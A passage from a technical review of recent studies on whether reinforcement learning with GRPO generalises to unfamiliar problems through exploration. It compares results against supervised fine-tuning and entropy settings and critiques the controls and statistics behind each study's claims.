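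They also prove that the policy gradient credits each token with the change it makes to the model's chance of success, and that GRPO does the same on average when groups are large. But this is true of any strategy, including a lucky guess, which raises the chance of success from almost nothing to near certainty in a few tokens. A model that always derives successfully gets no credit for the steps, because it was already going to succeed. Derivation therefore gets credit only where the model might otherwise have guessed and failed, as in the example with success rates of 90% and 10%.

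Two further experiments by Pang and Wang support the general idea. One cut the response limit from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000, and the other added restrictions, such as which digits could come first. Both changes led the model to use derivation, the better strategy, more often on the harder tests, even though the shorter limit left it less room to explore within each response.

However, accuracy didn't always rise with derivation. A mixture with three one-answer tasks for every original task produced the most derivation, but a mixture with equal numbers of each scored higher. In a sample of problems on which the two models disagreed, the model trained on the three-to-one mixture made more mistakes carrying out its strategy and sometimes gave too few answers.

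The choice of strategy cannot explain the whole gain on Length Change either. The original model used derivation in 48% of its responses there and scored 6.0% overall, so its derivations scored at most 12.5% on average. The second model used derivation in 91.6% of responses. If it had been no better at derivation, it would have scored at most about 11.5%, but it scored 25.2%. It therefore seems to have got better at derivation too, unless the problems on which the original model guessed were easier to derive. The added functions all add numbers to digits and keep only the last digit of the result. The Length Change functions use similar arithmetic, with remainders after division by five, so the extra tasks may have provided directly useful practice.

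### What the controls rule out

The second model trained on more functions, which might have helped by itself. Pang and Wang tested this by adding the same number of new functions with several right answers, and found no improvement. The number of functions therefore can't explain the gain, but the kind of function added still could.

The one-answer tasks weren't simply harder either. Training reward rose more slowly at first when they were included, then caught up. They are harder only for a model that guesses, and an efficient program can undo the one-answer functions more quickly because it never has to choose between several possible inputs.

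Pang and Wang repeated the comparison with a different set of original functions and again found a large gain on Length Change. However, their main results come from one base model, which they chose because it showed the effect clearly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the familiar test after training, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% within 20 steps. They didn't study either model further, so it isn't known whether a stronger model would abandon derivation in the same way.

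The comparison meets the condition of equal accuracy on familiar tasks. But Pang and Wang changed the training tasks and kept the sampling settings the same, so they didn't test wider exploration. Their result shows that the reward can determine which strategy carries over to unfamiliar problems.

### Does the model choose before it reasons?

Pang and Wang also trained a probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether it would derive or guess. With the original model, the probe did better than chance before the model had written any reasoning, but with the second, only after the model had gone through the function's code.

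Some functions lead to guessing more often than others, so a probe could do well just by recognising the function. To make the comparison with chance stricter, Pang and Wang shuffled the strategy labels only among problems with the same function and test set. A probe could score 76% on these shuffled labels, compared with 50% when they shuffled all the labels together.

The original model may start unfamiliar problems with a strategy already chosen, while the second model may base its choice more on the problem. But each model has read the whole prompt before it starts to reason, so an early choice can still depend on the problem. The second model also guessed less often, which left the probe fewer examples of guessing to learn from and may have made an early choice harder to detect.

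The second model did better on ordinary mathematics too, without any further training. It averaged 39.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 35.9% for the original trained model and 35.1% for the base model. However, nearly 90% of its lead over the original trained model comes from seven more correct answers on three small competitions.

### Starting reinforcement learning with higher entropy

*Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (Shen, 2026) came closer to varying exploration. It compared three ways of preparing the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B for reinforcement learning. Two versions imitated correct solutions from a 72-billion-parameter model, one with a system prompt and one without. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the smaller model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that the larger model gives each token. Imitating a single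 solution pushes the probability of each of its tokens towards 1, whereas matching the larger model's probabilities can leave some probability on alternative tokens.

Shen then trained all three with nearly the same GRPO settings on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. The out-of-distribution test was MathVista, a broader collection of visual mathematics questions. The entropy figures in the table come from the reinforcement learning stage.

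| Preparation | Entropy | Geometry3K pass@16, before RL | Geometry3K pass@16, after RL | MathVista pass@16, after RL | MathVista single answer, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 0.10–0.16 at first, later 0.07–0.11 | 74.4% | 73.4% | 89.7% | 68.0% |
| SFT, no system prompt | 0.015–0.04 | 72.4% | 73.5% | 88.6% | 70.6% |
| SFT, system prompt | 0.015–0.04 | 69.2% | 72.4% | 88.7% | 68.3% |

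Before reinforcement learning, the high-entropy model solved more of the geometry problems when given 16 attempts. Afterwards, the three models' scores were within about a point of each other. On MathVista, pass@16 was between 88.5% and 89.7% for all three models before and after reinforcement learning.

Shen calculated confidence intervals by resampling the test problems. The interval for the high-entropy model's initial lead of 5.2 points excluded zero, but the one for its lead of 2.0 points did not. All the intervals for differences after reinforcement learning included zero, as did the relevant ones on MathVista.

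These results don't rule out an effect of entropy. If an interval around 2.0 points includes zero, it probably extends at least two points in each direction, so an effect of a point or two after training could easily go unnoticed. The intervals also cover only the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Shen sampled answers with one random seed and had no independent training runs to show how much the results would vary with retraining. MathVista includes multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by luck in 16 varied attempts, so pass@16 may not separate the models well.

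The starting models differed in training data as well as entropy. Distillation used all 2,101 training problems, while SFT used only the 807 that the larger model had solved correctly in four attempts. The distilled model therefore had two possible advantages, higher entropy and more problems, but showed no detectable benefit on MathVista. However, the extra problems were also the hardest, and if training on them harmed the model, that could have hidden a benefit from entropy.

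Petrenko and colleagues found that high-entropy models adapted better to a second task. This is compatible with Shen's result, because Petrenko's models were trained on the second task, while Shen's had no training on MathVista.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise better because it explores?

Many researchers believe that reinforcement learning produces better out-of-distribution results than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They usually cite *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), who compared the two methods on textual and visual tasks. They concluded that models trained with reinforcement learning generalise better, while those trained with SFT tend to memorise their training data. Exploration is one possible explanation, since models don't explore during SFT.

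*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, which is that RL and SFT could differ in OOD results because they learn from different sets of problems. GRPO learns only from groups of attempts that mix successes and failures, so it concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. SFT learns from every example, including those far beyond the model's ability.

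To test this, Lu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each training problem. They labelled the problem easy if all eight were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They fine-tuned separate models on each kind, using the same number of problems for each. One task was to name the object in a photograph from ImageNet. Training on hard problems raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on familiar photographs by 7.1 points, but lowered it by 14.1 points on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions. Training on medium problems raised accuracy by 7.3 points on familiar photographs and 1.4 points on ImageNet-R.

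They also compared GRPO with SFT on different parts of the data. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter model. ImageNet-A contains photographs that are difficult for image classifiers, and Ref-L4 and Lisa test whether the model can locate an object from a description.

| Training | ImageNet (familiar) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Ref-L4 | Lisa | Average of the four OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
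| SFT, all examples | 93.7% | 49.6% | 39.1% | 72.2% | 69.6% | 57.6% |
| GRPO | 90.8% | 51.4% | 43.7% | 71.6% | 71.3% | 59.5% |
| SFT, medium only | 92.2% | 55.8% | 42.5% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 60.4% |
| SFT, easy and medium | 91.4% | 55.9% | 44.6% | 73.4% | 70.5% | 61.1% |

Lu and colleagues report the last average as 62.1%, but the four scores average 61.1%. SFT on medium examples beat GRPO by 0.9 points on average, although GRPO would be slightly ahead without ImageNet-R. GRPO's score on ImageNet-R also dropped sharply partway through training, so the two methods might rank differently in another run. The results are stronger evidence that filtered SFT can match GRPO on these tasks than that it beats GRPO.

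A model can therefore do about as well on these out-of-distribution tasks without learning from its own attempts, although Lu and colleagues did use such attempts to sort the data. This doesn't prove that GRPO's advantage comes from the same filtering, since two methods can reach similar scores for different reasons. The answers were also object names or positions in an image, and exploration might matter more for problems that need long solutions.

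Hard examples made up 13.5% of the full dataset, but even at 5% of the training data, accuracy was 3.7 points lower on ImageNet-R and 2.5 points lower on ImageNet-A than with no hard examples. Hard examples also produced much larger updates to the model's parameters, which may explain how a small share of them could lower accuracy this much.

### When the comparison is unfair to SFT

In *Forge*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on ten optimisation tasks, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. Before this training, the model averaged 50.4% across five benchmarks in mathematics, logic, science and following instructions. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 53.6%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 38.4%. They explicitly attribute the poor result of supervised fine-tuning to its lack of exploration.

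But the two training methods differed in other ways. SFT used solutions from another model and a learning rate 25 times as high, and it lacked the penalty for departing from the base model that Li and colleagues used in reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model scored only 18.7% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions where random guessing would score about 25%, so it may often have failed to give a usable answer. That would suggest that fine-tuning damaged the model generally, rather than that the model failed to learn a strategy that carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

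Shen's experiment shows how much the SFT settings can matter. After 100 steps of SFT without a system prompt, the model scored 2.1 points higher on MathVista than the base model. After 200 steps, it scored 9.5 points lower. Testing only the longer run would have made SFT look much worse at generalising, although neither run involved exploration.

### Better first answers without wider coverage

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested whether models could combine familiar parts in new ways. In SCAN, one of their four benchmarks, a model turns a command such as "jump twice and turn left" into a sequence of actions. The test commands use familiar words and rules in combinations the model hasn't seen, and in one version they also require longer action sequences than any in training.

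Fu and Liu used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning from scratch was unstable, so they applied GRPO after SFT and compared the results with SFT alone. GRPO improved accuracy on all four benchmarks, with the largest gain on the longer SCAN commands for Llama.

They also measured accuracy over several attempts. The table gives Llama's results on the longer SCAN commands and on CFQ, where the model turns questions into database queries. One version of GRPO rewarded only completely correct answers, and the other gave partial credit for correct components and structure.

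| Training | SCAN, pass@1 | SCAN, pass@10 | CFQ, pass@1 | CFQ, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11.0% | 23.8% | 77.9% | 83.3% |
| GRPO, pass-or-fail reward | 18.6% | 23.8% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| GRPO, partial credit | 23.9% | 24.4% | 83.4% | 83.6% |

On SCAN, the model trained using GRPO with partial credit did as well in one attempt as the SFT model did in ten. With ten attempts, all three models did about equally well. GRPO mainly increased the chance of correct answers that the SFT model could already produce. This helps someone who wants a single answer, but the results are little evidence that exploration in training helped the model solve more kinds of unfamiliar problem.

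When the SFT models made mistakes, their answers contained more three-token sequences that were common in the training data. Fu and Liu take this as evidence that SFT encourages models to copy familiar patterns, and that GRPO reduces this copying. Partial credit reduced it more than the pass-or-fail reward did, but the two versions had similar overall accuracy.

What a model learned in pretraining may limit how much reinforcement learning can add. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, analysed training with a penalty for departing from the base model. If the base model gives correct answers with probability $Q$, the best policy under this objective gives them with probability

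$$\frac{aQ}{1-Q+aQ}$$

where $a$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. With $a = 100$, a success rate of 1% rises to about 50%, but a rate of one in a million rises only to one in ten thousand.

The formula applies only to the training problems, so Ni and colleagues tested unfamiliar tasks separately. They trained small models from scratch on tasks of substituting and rotating characters in a string, and controlled how much of each unfamiliar task the models saw in pretraining. Training with GRPO improved performance on an unfamiliar task only when the task overlapped substantially with what the model had learned in pretraining. This suggests that exploration helps mainly where pretraining has already made a useful method reasonably likely.

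### Do more kinds of training task help?

Developers can also broaden training by varying the tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that the variety of tasks improves generalisation more than the amount of data does, but their evidence for a benefit on unfamiliar tasks is modest. Training on ten optimisation tasks raised the average across five benchmarks from 50.4% to 53.6%. Training on mathematics alone gave 53.9%, and combining the two gave 54.2%.

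Two of the five benchmarks are mathematical, so they aren't really unfamiliar to a model trained on mathematics. On the other three, the combined training averaged 54.9%, against 53.7% for the optimisation tasks alone and 53.4% for mathematics alone. The extra variety may have helped slightly, but a difference of about one point could easily change with another training run.

Changing the reward made a larger difference than adding mathematics did. In the main experiment, a better solution to an optimisation problem earned a higher reward. When Li and colleagues used a pass-or-fail reward on the same ten tasks, the average score across all five benchmarks was 51.1%, 0.7 points above the base model. Without a reward that distinguished good solutions from acceptable ones, training on ten kinds of task did not produce most of the gain.

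Pang and Wang's results also suggest that the kind of variety matters. Adding functions with one right answer helped their model, but adding functions with several didn't.

Pang and Wang tried the same idea in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes to target squares. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct either on ordinary puzzles alone or on an equal mixture of ordinary puzzles and smaller ones with a strict limit on moves. With ordinary puzzles alone, the success rate rose to 24% over 60 training steps and then fell below 10%. With the mixture, it climbed steadily to about 30%. Adding the stricter puzzles made training more stable, but Pang and Wang didn't use this experiment to test whether either model could solve unfamiliar kinds of puzzle.
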